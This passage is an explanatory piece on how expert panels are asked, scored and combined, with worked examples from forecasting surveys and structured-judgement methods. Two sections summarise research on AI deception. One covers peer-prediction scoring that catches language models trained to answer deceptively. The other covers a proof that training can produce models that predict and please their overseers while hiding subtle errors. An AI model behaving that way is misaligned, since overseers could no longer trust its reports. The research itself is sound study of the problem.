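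These figures assume that panellists start from the same beliefs, update them correctly and answer honestly. They also assume a panel so large that one person can't shift the shares. In a panel of three, a single changed vote moves the share of rejections by 33 percentage points. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version of Prelec's method for small groups in 2012. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and others as showing that Prelec's method improved honesty in online surveys.

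An honest answer can still be wrong. If a quarter of the panel rejected the proof because of an error in a textbook that the others had never read, their verdicts would also score 0.92.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues rely on recruiting forecasters with strong records. They divide the forecasters into two teams and pay each one for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the easiest way to predict its answer is to look for the truth too.

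Several outcomes can be stable. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all guess zero, all submit 100 million after a quick search, or all submit 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they can only win by doing it too.

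A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. A subtle flaw in a proof may be much harder to find. If each person has a 1% chance, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time, and an expert on the other team who has found the flaw will usually do better to forecast as if it didn't exist.

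Known biases cause a similar problem. In the method's mathematical model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the others, so their best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the average they expect from everyone else. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer is 10, expects the others to average 16, and gives matching three times as much weight as truth. The best report is (10 + 3 × 16) / 4 = 14.5. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from each other. That is plausible for elections and economic statistics, where these forecasters have been tested many times, but less plausible for a new kind of AI-generated conclusion.

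#### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether the method reduces accuracy by asking 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes. Another group could win the same prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

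Measured in standard deviations relative to the control group's mean, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 in the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 in the group paid for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 in the control group. On a measure that used participants' whole range of estimates, the group paid for accuracy did slightly but significantly better than the group paid for matching (−0.61 compared with −0.51). The two paid groups spent about the same time on the survey.

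This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a trusted panel as to predict the world. It is weaker evidence for the full method, because the participants were not scored against each other. Instead, they had to match 17 superforecasters who were competing to predict actual outcomes, which firmly tied the target to the truth. That tie is missing when two teams are paid only for matching each other.

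In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's answers. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies, though nobody can observe the deaths under policies that governments didn't adopt. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasters converged and that their policy recommendations hold up well against later research on the policies. The comparison with later research is more informative, since the convergence shows little when forecasters are paid to converge.

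In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using the method to forecast risks to humanity's survival and to rate the quality of questions and explanations. The method is attractive for these uses because outcomes arrive too late or not at all, but without outcomes nobody could tell if both teams were wrong.

### The "rapid progress" question

Readers can mistake even a well-designed peer forecast for a forecast of the event itself. This happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts about AI. The panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. The institute then asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end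 of 2030, say each scenario best matched what had happened.

The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why a share of votes differs from a probability.

The chance a panellist gives an outcome can be far from the share of votes they expect it to receive. Suppose a panellist expects 80% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it is slower. If the panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, the expected share of votes is 0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 20, or about 34%. A panellist with the same view of their colleagues who forecasts a 23% share must think rapid progress has only a 5% chance.

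Nobody can correct the published figure this way, because it isn't clear how the panellists interpreted the question. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and others may have predicted the vote.

The institute changed the wording of its report but defended the question. It wanted to be able to score the answers in 2030, even if people still disagreed about which scenario had come true. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, added that asking panellists about their peers separates a stubborn panellist's own view from their forecast of the group's view. titotal agreed that questions need to be scorable, but replied that one number can't separate a panellist's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who gives rapid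 progress a 50% probability and trusts the panel completely would give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel votes by tossing coins.

The institute also argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence. That is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. But the figure was easy to quote and appeared to answer what many readers most wanted to know. titotal recommended first asking for the probability of each scenario directly, which is what readers need, and then asking how the panel will vote, which can be scored. In 2026, the panel also gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

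### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions and don't need paying. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several language models answer the same question. Another model, which may be much weaker, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 25%, it scores ln 2.5, or 0.92. An empty answer barely changes the estimate, so it scores about zero.

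Qiu and colleagues state two theorems about honest answering, in which each model gives the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. If all the models have the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to each other, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If their prior beliefs differ, honest answering is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are enough models and their beliefs are varied but not wildly different. The theorems don't cover models that coordinate their lies, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

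Their experiments suggest that the method can work even with a very weak assessor. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an assessor with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

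In the retraining experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if most of the models shared the same false belief, as current models may well. The models in the experiment also date from 2024 or earlier.

#### Asking whether two answers share a source

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a simpler test. A language model is shown two responses and asked whether both seem to describe the same source, such as an article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises plus the share of different-source pairs, minus 1. If it gets 80% of the first kind and 70% of the second right, the score is 0.5. Guessing gives zero. As with human referees, generic text earns no reward because the score subtracts what unrelated answers have in common.

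An established result in information theory supports the method. A model can't increase the information its response shares with another model's by merely distorting or discarding what it learned from the source. Robertson and Koyejo add a theorem that limits how much shared information anyone can safely claim to have found in a limited sample without knowing in advance how responses are distributed. With the standard measure, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of information shared, while bounded measures such as theirs avoid that problem. The theorem doesn't show that overlapping answers are true.

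The score separated faithful responses from lazy or manipulated ones in all ten tests, which covered translation, summaries and peer review. It also held up better than direct AI judges against distracting patterns added to the text. But overlap is not the same as accuracy. For example, summaries of news articles that introduced a conspiracy theory scored 0.623, almost the same as the human reference summaries at 0.636. A direct judge that couldn't see the article did far worse, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.777 and the human ones 0.117.

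Peer review, the task most like refereeing a proof, was the hardest. The score ranked pairs of faithful reviews above pairs that included a bad one 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Robertson and Koyejo warn that the score measures information shared with peers and not correctness. They didn't test models that pad their answers with details from the source to increase the overlap.

### An impossibility result for training honest AI

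A convenor might hope to avoid panels by training an AI system to say what it believes, including about matters that people can't check. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad approach to it can't guarantee success.

Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and reward it when its answer matches their own assessment. The model could learn to report what it believes about the code, or it could learn to predict what the engineers will say. As long as the engineers are right, both strategies give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only when the code has an error too subtle for the engineers to notice. An honest model would report the error, while a model that predicts the engineers' assessment would answer that the code is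 correct.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineers make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward will predict the engineers instead of being honest. If the engineers make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or one that predicts the engineers. The second result applies to any training method that doesn't favor some models over others when they do equally well during training.

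The proof shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that the training will usually fail. Training might still favour honest models for another reason, such as honesty being simpler to learn. The result also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

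Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers earn the best scores under their peer prediction method, given certain assumptions about the other models. A model trained on those scores could still have learned another strategy that earns the same reward in training but leads it to behave differently later.

Human forecasters who predict a judge's verdicts pose much the same problem. As long as the judge is right, a forecaster who studies history will give the same answers as one who studies the judge. More verdicts of the same quality won't distinguish them, so the organizer should reserve part of the budget for a few much deeper checks, such as an experiment, a formal proof or a month of a specialist's time. If forecasters know that any claim may get such a check, and that their pay will then depend on the result, they have a reason to report a flaw they expect the usual judge to miss.

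## Asking every expert the same question

Any payment scheme compares panellists' answers with a benchmark, such as an outcome or their peers' answers. The comparison means little if panellists answered different questions, as some probably did with the "rapid progress" question. To avoid this, a convenor has to specify the claim, the definitions, the answer scale and the evidence panellists may use. Two panellists who agree on what a claim means can still give different answers because one ran the code and the other read only the summary, or because one uses "likely" to mean 60% and the other 85%.

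The order of questions matters too. A referee who has just listed a report's errors will probably rate it lower than one who rates it first. Using the same order for everyone makes the answers comparable, but any effect of that order will be present in all of them. If the convenor randomises the order instead, they can measure the effect by comparing experts who answered in different orders. This requires a large panel, because in a panel of three the effect would look like disagreement between experts.

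### From a vague question to a precise one

Suppose an AI system has written a report concluding that a drug protects people against dementia. The table shows how a convenor could make a vague question about the report more precise.

| Question | What panellists could still read differently |
|---|---|
| Is this AI-written report right? | Whether "right" refers to the main conclusion, the reasoning or every statement |
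| Is the report right that the drug protects against dementia? | Whether the drug has to cause the difference, who takes it and for how long |
| Does taking the drug for five years reduce the risk of dementia in people over 65? | How large a reduction counts, and how sure to be before saying yes |
| How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that taking the drug for five years reduces that risk by at least 10%? | What evidence to use, and what would settle the question |
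| Using only the report, its data and its code, how likely is it that the five-year trial ending in 2029 will report at least 10% fewer dementia diagnoses in people over 65 on the drug than in those on placebo? | What happens if the trial stops early |

The convenor should also say what counts as an answer. Here, experts could give one whole number from 0 to 100, or leave the answer blank and explain why they can't judge. The instructions could add that the trial's first published result settles the question, and that nobody will score the answers if the trial stops early.

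The last version is the easiest to score, but it is about the trial's result rather than the drug's true effect. If the true reduction is 12% and the trial's estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the estimate will fall below 10% about a third of the time. So a panellist who is certain that the true reduction is 12% should answer only about 66%. A convenor who needs to know what panellists think of the drug should also ask the fourth question.

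Experts can apply different standards even with careful written descriptions of every score, as the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did. Having a few people answer a draft while explaining aloud what they think each question means can reveal such problems early. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, says in its *FAQ* that it tests its questions this way.

### What narrow questions leave out

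The final question in the table covers only one claim in the report. The convenor could add others, such as whether the code reproduces the published figures and whether the cited papers support the text, but someone would still have to combine the answers. Suppose the report's conclusion depends on five steps, and a panellist gives each a 90% chance of being right. The average is 90%, but if errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If all five steps depend on one dataset and would fail together, the chance is closer to 90%. An expert who judges the report as a whole can take into account how the steps depend on each other, which is lost when the five answers are averaged.

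A list of narrow questions also leaves out any flaw that its author didn't foresee. A convenor can ask for an overall judgement before the narrow questions influence it, and end by asking what the list missed. If a panellist approves every part but distrusts the whole, their explanation may be more useful than any of the scores.

### How wording moves AI researchers

AI Impacts' surveys give some of the best evidence that wording affects experts' answers. AI Impacts asks some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gets one version at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions. An occupation consists of tasks, so the predicted date for occupations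 should be no later than the date for tasks.

In every round, the researchers instead gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The latest round, from December 2024, had answers from 1,580 researchers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts published this round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes it. The table adds earlier figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

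| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI has advanced so much since December 2024 that researchers would probably give earlier dates now. The gap between the two dates is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all four rounds. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as judge or priest, that they can't imagine a machine doing. A journalist who quotes only one of the dates gives a misleading picture of what AI researchers expect.

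AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking some researchers for the year by which a milestone has, for example, a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. A researcher with a settled view should give matching answers to both. But in the 2016 survey, researchers asked when the "every task" milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

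To turn such answers into one date, AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

#### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, in three versions: as a result of AI advances, as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI, and as a result of AI advances within 100 years. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. In 2023, however, the median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the other two. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The second median may have been higher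 because naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

AI Impacts reasonably argues that the main finding is robust, since the median was at least 5% under every wording, but more precise figures depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

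The format of the answer may matter far more. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some respondents gave the risk of extinction as a percentage. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Bouchard (2025) reports in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the second group's estimates were about 750,000 times lower. A difference of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 15 million.

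AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny, because someone who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. These are good arguments, but they don't establish which format gives more accurate answers. The experiment also changed two things at once, so the lightning example may have acted as an anchor. A convenor who expects very small probabilities should test both formats before choosing one for the whole panel.

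### Checking one expert's consistency

A convenor can measure a panellist's noise by asking the same questions twice. Suppose a panellist gives probabilities for five claims and answers again a month later, with no new evidence. The answers change by +10, −6, +4, −12 and +8 percentage points. The squares of these changes average 72. Both answers contain noise, so this average is twice the noise variance, and the variance is 36. Noise therefore typically shifts a single answer from this panellist by 6 points.

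The check works badly if panellists remember their first answers, so the convenor should mix the repeated questions with new ones. It also works badly if the world changes between the first and second answers. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same question about AI's impact to its expert panel in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, and the answers rose. Independent noise would mostly cancel out across the panel, so a general rise suggests that the experts changed their minds, but it can't show how much of any one expert's change was noise.

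Changing the wording between rounds makes the comparison even harder. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. But *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the 2019 survey reworded many questions and even changed the definition of the milestone. The 14-year shift may reflect new beliefs, new wording or both.

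#### Answers that must fit together

Another check uses questions whose answers are logically related. Suppose a panellist gives a 70% chance that a proof is correct and, ten questions later, a 50% chance that it contains a fatal error. If a proof is correct exactly when it has no fatal error, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

Under the quadratic score, this panellist is certain to lose more than necessary. If the proof is correct, the losses on the two questions total 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it is wrong, they total 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Answers of 60% and 40% would have lost 0.32 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, which is 0.02 less in each. The convenor therefore knows, before anyone has checked the proof, that the panellist could have done better.

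Less obvious contradictions are common when one judgement depends on another. Suppose a panellist gives an AI-generated hypothesis a 40% chance of being true. They think a planned experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a positive result should be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. If the panellist says 70%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but the convenor can't tell which from this check. The convenor should return all four and let the panellist decide what to change.

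Coherent answers can still be badly wrong, since a panellist who wrongly gives the hypothesis a 1% chance can adjust the other numbers to match. Discarding panellists for incoherent answers is also risky, because the question may have confused them. If half the panel fails the same check, the convenor should probably rewrite the question.

### Rubrics and The Unjournal

A rubric is a fixed form that tells panellists which qualities to judge and how to score them. First Proof's four grades were a simple rubric. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of economics and policy research, uses a more detailed one, in which evaluators rate a paper overall and on qualities such as its methods, evidence, clarity, openness and relevance to global priorities. According to The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, each paper usually gets two evaluators, who earn $350–450 each,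 and the whole process costs about $1,700.

The ratings are percentiles, so a score of 50 places a paper in the middle of a comparison group. Evaluators also give a credible interval, a range they think very probably contains the right figure. The interval helps readers interpret disagreement. If one evaluator says 50 with a range of 30 to 75, and another says 70 with a range of 45 to 90, they may both be unsure. If their ranges were 45 to 55 and 65 to 75, they would really disagree.

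No one can check a paper's true quality percentile against an outcome, so evaluators also predict which tier of journal will publish the paper, which will be known later. A good journal can publish a bad paper, so the prediction tests how well evaluators understand journals as well as how well they judge research.

In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) planned to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate the same papers as human evaluators, on the same criteria. In a later pilot on 55 papers, GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion. As with the AI jury in the South African study, whether that is good depends on how closely the human evaluators agree with each other.

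#### Agreement on the wrong thing

One objection to rubrics is that they can produce agreement on the wrong thing, as happened in The Unjournal's pilot. The Unjournal had GPT-5 Pro score how well the AI's criticisms of each paper matched those of the human evaluators. For a paper on expert forecasts, GPT-5 Pro reported that the AI had covered 88% of the human criticisms. But one match, scored at 90%, paired two different criticisms about the cost of materials. The humans had found a unit conversion error, while the AI had objected to the wording of a question about amino acids, a problem that the paper's authors had already acknowledged.

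For the other paper, on forest regeneration, GPT-5 Pro again reported 88% coverage, but the humans placed the paper at the 50th percentile and the AI placed it at the 87th. The AI may have found the same problems and considered them less serious. But it seems to have missed one of the humans' most important points, that the paper trained its prediction model on information from the period it was meant to predict. GPT-5 Pro scored that point as a 75% match with the AI's criticisms about whether the results would hold elsewhere.

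The Unjournal discovered both problems because people read the criticisms themselves, and in the second case the overall ratings were also a warning sign. A convenor can look for such problems by planting a serious error in some reports and checking whether their scores fall. The convenor can also have two groups write rubrics separately. If the two rubrics produce very different rankings of the same reports, at least one measures something the convenor didn't intend. Such problems are not a reason to give up rubrics, since experts without one can also agree for bad reasons, and it is then harder to find out why.

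### Varying the wording for AI judges

A convenor can put the same question to a language model in fifty different wordings, and the model won't remember the earlier ones. In *Opinion Fuzzing*, published in December 2025, Gooen proposed using this to measure how much an AI judge's answer depends on how the question is asked. The convenor varies the model, the wording and the perspective the model is told to take, such as an economist's or an engineer's, and then examines the whole spread of answers instead of only the average.

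For example, a single model might estimate a 65% chance that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. If other models and other wordings of the question give answers spread over 50 percentage points, an investor should trust that estimate much less. Gooen estimated that 400 short queries would cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model. Averaging repeated queries, one part of the idea, already had a good record. In one AI forecasting competition in late 2024, 76% of the prize winners had done it.

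Using more test items doesn't remove the effect of wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that rephrasing a prompt or switching the AI judge can reverse a ranking, and that the usual margins of error ignore this. Suppose a change of wording typically moves an AI judge's average score by 3 points, and its scores for individual items have a standard deviation of 30. With 100 items, the usual standard error is 30/√100 = 3 points. With 10,000 items it is only 0.3 points, but a change of wording still typically moves the average by 3. Averaging over nine wordings with independent effects would reduce the typical effect of wording to 1 point.

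A small human panel can't use this method, because experts remember their earlier answers and charge for their time. If three experts each saw a different wording, the convenor also couldn't tell whether their answers differed because of the wording or because they disagreed. Small panels therefore need one well-tested wording, while a survey of a thousand people can randomise the wording, as AI Impacts does.

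Gooen acknowledged that if none of the models can answer the question correctly, varying the wording may only produce answers clustered closely around a wrong one. He also thought researchers should test whether simulated perspectives capture real disagreements between experts before anyone relies on them.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered AI Impacts' general question about catastrophe. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among AI researchers. Many of the models may have learned from the same published estimates, including those from the surveys. Asking the models again in the "1 in X" format would show how much of their agreement depends on the wording.

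## Procedures for collecting and combining expert judgements

A convenor has to decide whether panellists should talk to each other and how to combine their answers. Discussion can spread information that only one panellist has, but it also lets a confident or senior member sway everyone else. Researchers developed four well-known procedures to manage this trade-off, but they designed them for human forecasts and risk estimates, not for judging AI output.

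Suppose five specialists estimate what percentage of an AI system's proofs contain a serious error. In the Delphi method, which dates from work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, each specialist sends an estimate with reasons to a coordinator, without meeting the others. The coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the specialists revise their estimates. This process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the estimates stop changing much.

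Five panellists might answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 20% in the first round, and 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 8% in the second. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody was deferring to a famous name. But the average fell from 7.6% to 5.6%, mainly because the panellist who answered 20% moved towards the others. If that panellist had noticed a kind of error that the others overlooked, the second round probably made the panel less accurate. Circulating the reasons for extreme answers gives the other panellists a chance to move towards those answers instead.

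The repliCATS project's *Resources for repliCATS participants* describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) as a type of Delphi. Each panellist studies the question alone and records a first estimate with reasons. The group then compares these answers and discusses why they differ. Afterwards each panellist privately gives a second estimate, and the convenor combines the second estimates with a formula. Panellists don't have to reach agreement, so a lone dissenter faces little social pressure to change their estimate.

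The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, seeks one answer that the whole group accepts. Panellists first make private judgements, which a facilitator plots as probability curves for the group to discuss. The group then agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer might draw after hearing the discussion, so panellists can accept it without giving up their own opinions. The facilitator tests the curve by stating what it implies, such as a one-in-ten chance that more than 12% of the proofs are flawed. Readers can't see how much the panellists disagreed unless the convenor also publishes the first judgements.

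Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' answers without requiring the experts to agree. They answer the real questions along with test questions from their field, to which the convenor knows the answers or soon will. Those who do well on the test questions get more weight on the real ones.

| Procedure | Dominant voices | Anchoring | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answers are anonymous | First answers are independent, but the summary can anchor later ones | No direct remedy, and convergence can look like certainty |
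| IDEA | Panellists answer privately before and after the discussion | First answers are independent | For quantities, panellists give the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess |
| Sheffield | The facilitator draws out quieter members | Panellists make private judgements first | The facilitator checks what the curve implies |
| Classical model | Weight depends on test answers, not on standing | Experts usually answer separately | Experts whose ranges miss too often lose weight |

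### Weighting experts by their test results

In the classical model, experts usually answer each question with three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These numbers create four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten test questions, the true values should fall in these intervals 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times on average.

Suppose they actually fall there 2, 4, 2 and 2 times. Four of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten, which suggests overconfidence. Cooke's model measures the mismatch by multiplying each observed count by the logarithm of its ratio to the expected count, then doubling the total:

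2 × [2 ln(2/0.5) + 4 ln(4/4.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 2 ln(2/0.5)] ≈ 6.90

The calibration score is the approximate probability that an expert with accurate ranges would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes it as the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities were accurate. A mismatch of 6.90 gives a score of about 0.075, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, while counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 would score 0.0018.

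An expert could get good calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 creates intervals covering 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale. The information score multiplies each interval's probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the interval's share of the scale:

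2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) ≈ 1.15

An expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The model averages these scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. It can also give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

Suppose the first expert has narrow ranges and a calibration score of 0.075, for a weight of 0.086. The second has wide ranges that contained all ten answers, five in each half, for a calibration score of 0.55 and a weight of 0.125. The second expert gets 59% of the total weight and the first gets 41%. A third expert with the first one's narrow ranges but a calibration score of 0.0018 would get about 1%. Calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds and information scores usually vary much less, so narrow ranges rarely make up for an overconfident expert's low calibration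 score.

#### Whether the weights work on new questions

Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a strong reason to test experts. In all but one study, weighting experts by performance produced a better combined answer on the test questions than weighting them equally.

Performance weights, which depend on how well each expert answers test questions, had been tested on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that a fair test needs questions that played no part in setting the weights. He removed test questions one at a time and predicted the answer to each using weights based on the rest. Performance weights then had no clear advantage over equal weights.

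Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. For example, suppose the test removes a question on which the true value fell below the range given by the expert with counts of 2, 4, 2 and 2. The counts become 1, 4, 2 and 2, and the expert's calibration score rises from 0.075 to 0.20. The expert therefore gets extra weight when the panel is tested on the removed question, which they got wrong. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews later tests that split the questions into one set for choosing weights and another for checking them.

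Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions in each of the 33 studies to set performance weights, then tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. They produced considerably narrower combined ranges, but these were less well calibrated. The advantage therefore seems real but smaller than on the original questions, and a convenor who mainly worries that the range will miss the truth may still prefer equal weights.

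Luck also affects the weights. With many test questions, the calibration scores of perfectly accurate experts would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts took the test, one would score more than three times as high as the other about a third of the time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested whether luck could explain all the differences between experts. They extended the set to 49 studies and randomly shuffled experts' answers within each panel. The shuffled panels varied less than the real ones, so some experts seem to be consistently better than others.

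Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. For a panel on AI-generated proofs, finding test questions would probably be the hardest part. A convenor could use the same system's earlier proofs if specialists have already checked them and the results of those checks are not public. Flaws in an older system's proofs may be a poor test, though, if the new system makes subtler mistakes.

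### Turning several answers into one

The choice of formula matters most when one panellist disagrees sharply with the others. Suppose five referees put the probability that a proof is correct at 2%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The referee at 2% thinks a particular step fails.

| Rule | Combined answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | 50% |
| Median | 60% |
| Average log odds | 41% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | The proof is flawed |

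The median does not reflect how strongly the dissenter objects, and would still be 60% if they had said 59% instead of 2%. This limits the effect of an extreme answer, whether it is careless or well-founded.

Pooling log odds means converting each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), averaging the results and converting back. This gives near-certain answers more weight than a simple mean does. If the dissenter said 0.01% instead of 2%, the pooled answer would drop from 41% to 19%, but the mean would hardly change. A convenor should therefore pool log odds only if panellists can distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.01% chance, and must not accept answers of 0% or 100%.

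The surprisingly popular rule, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, uses the same votes and predictions as the Bayesian truth serum and picks the verdict that is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose the four who accept the proof each expect 5% of votes to be against it, and the dissenter expects 30%. The average prediction is 10%, but the actual share is 20%, so the rule picks "flawed" even though it received only one vote out of five. The rule works well when a minority knows something and realises that others don't. In a panel of five, however, a single mistaken referee can produce the same result.

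All three averages can also understate the strength of the combined evidence. Suppose two referees start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, getting 49 to 9, or 84%. The averages are still 70%, which is correct only if both referees found the same evidence.

For simple votes, the best weights are the log odds of each expert's chance of being right, provided their errors are independent. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The last expert's weight is 2.2, more than the other four combined, so the weighted vote always follows that expert and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time.

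A convenor doesn't need to know these rates exactly. Abramowitz and colleagues show that a chair who is right only 60% of the time, and judges experts by how often they agree with the chair, would still produce weights that are right 89.8% of the time. The chair underestimates how much better the best expert is but still ranks the experts correctly. This calculation assumes the chair and experts don't share errors. A chair who shares a popular mistake would give extra weight to the people who make it.

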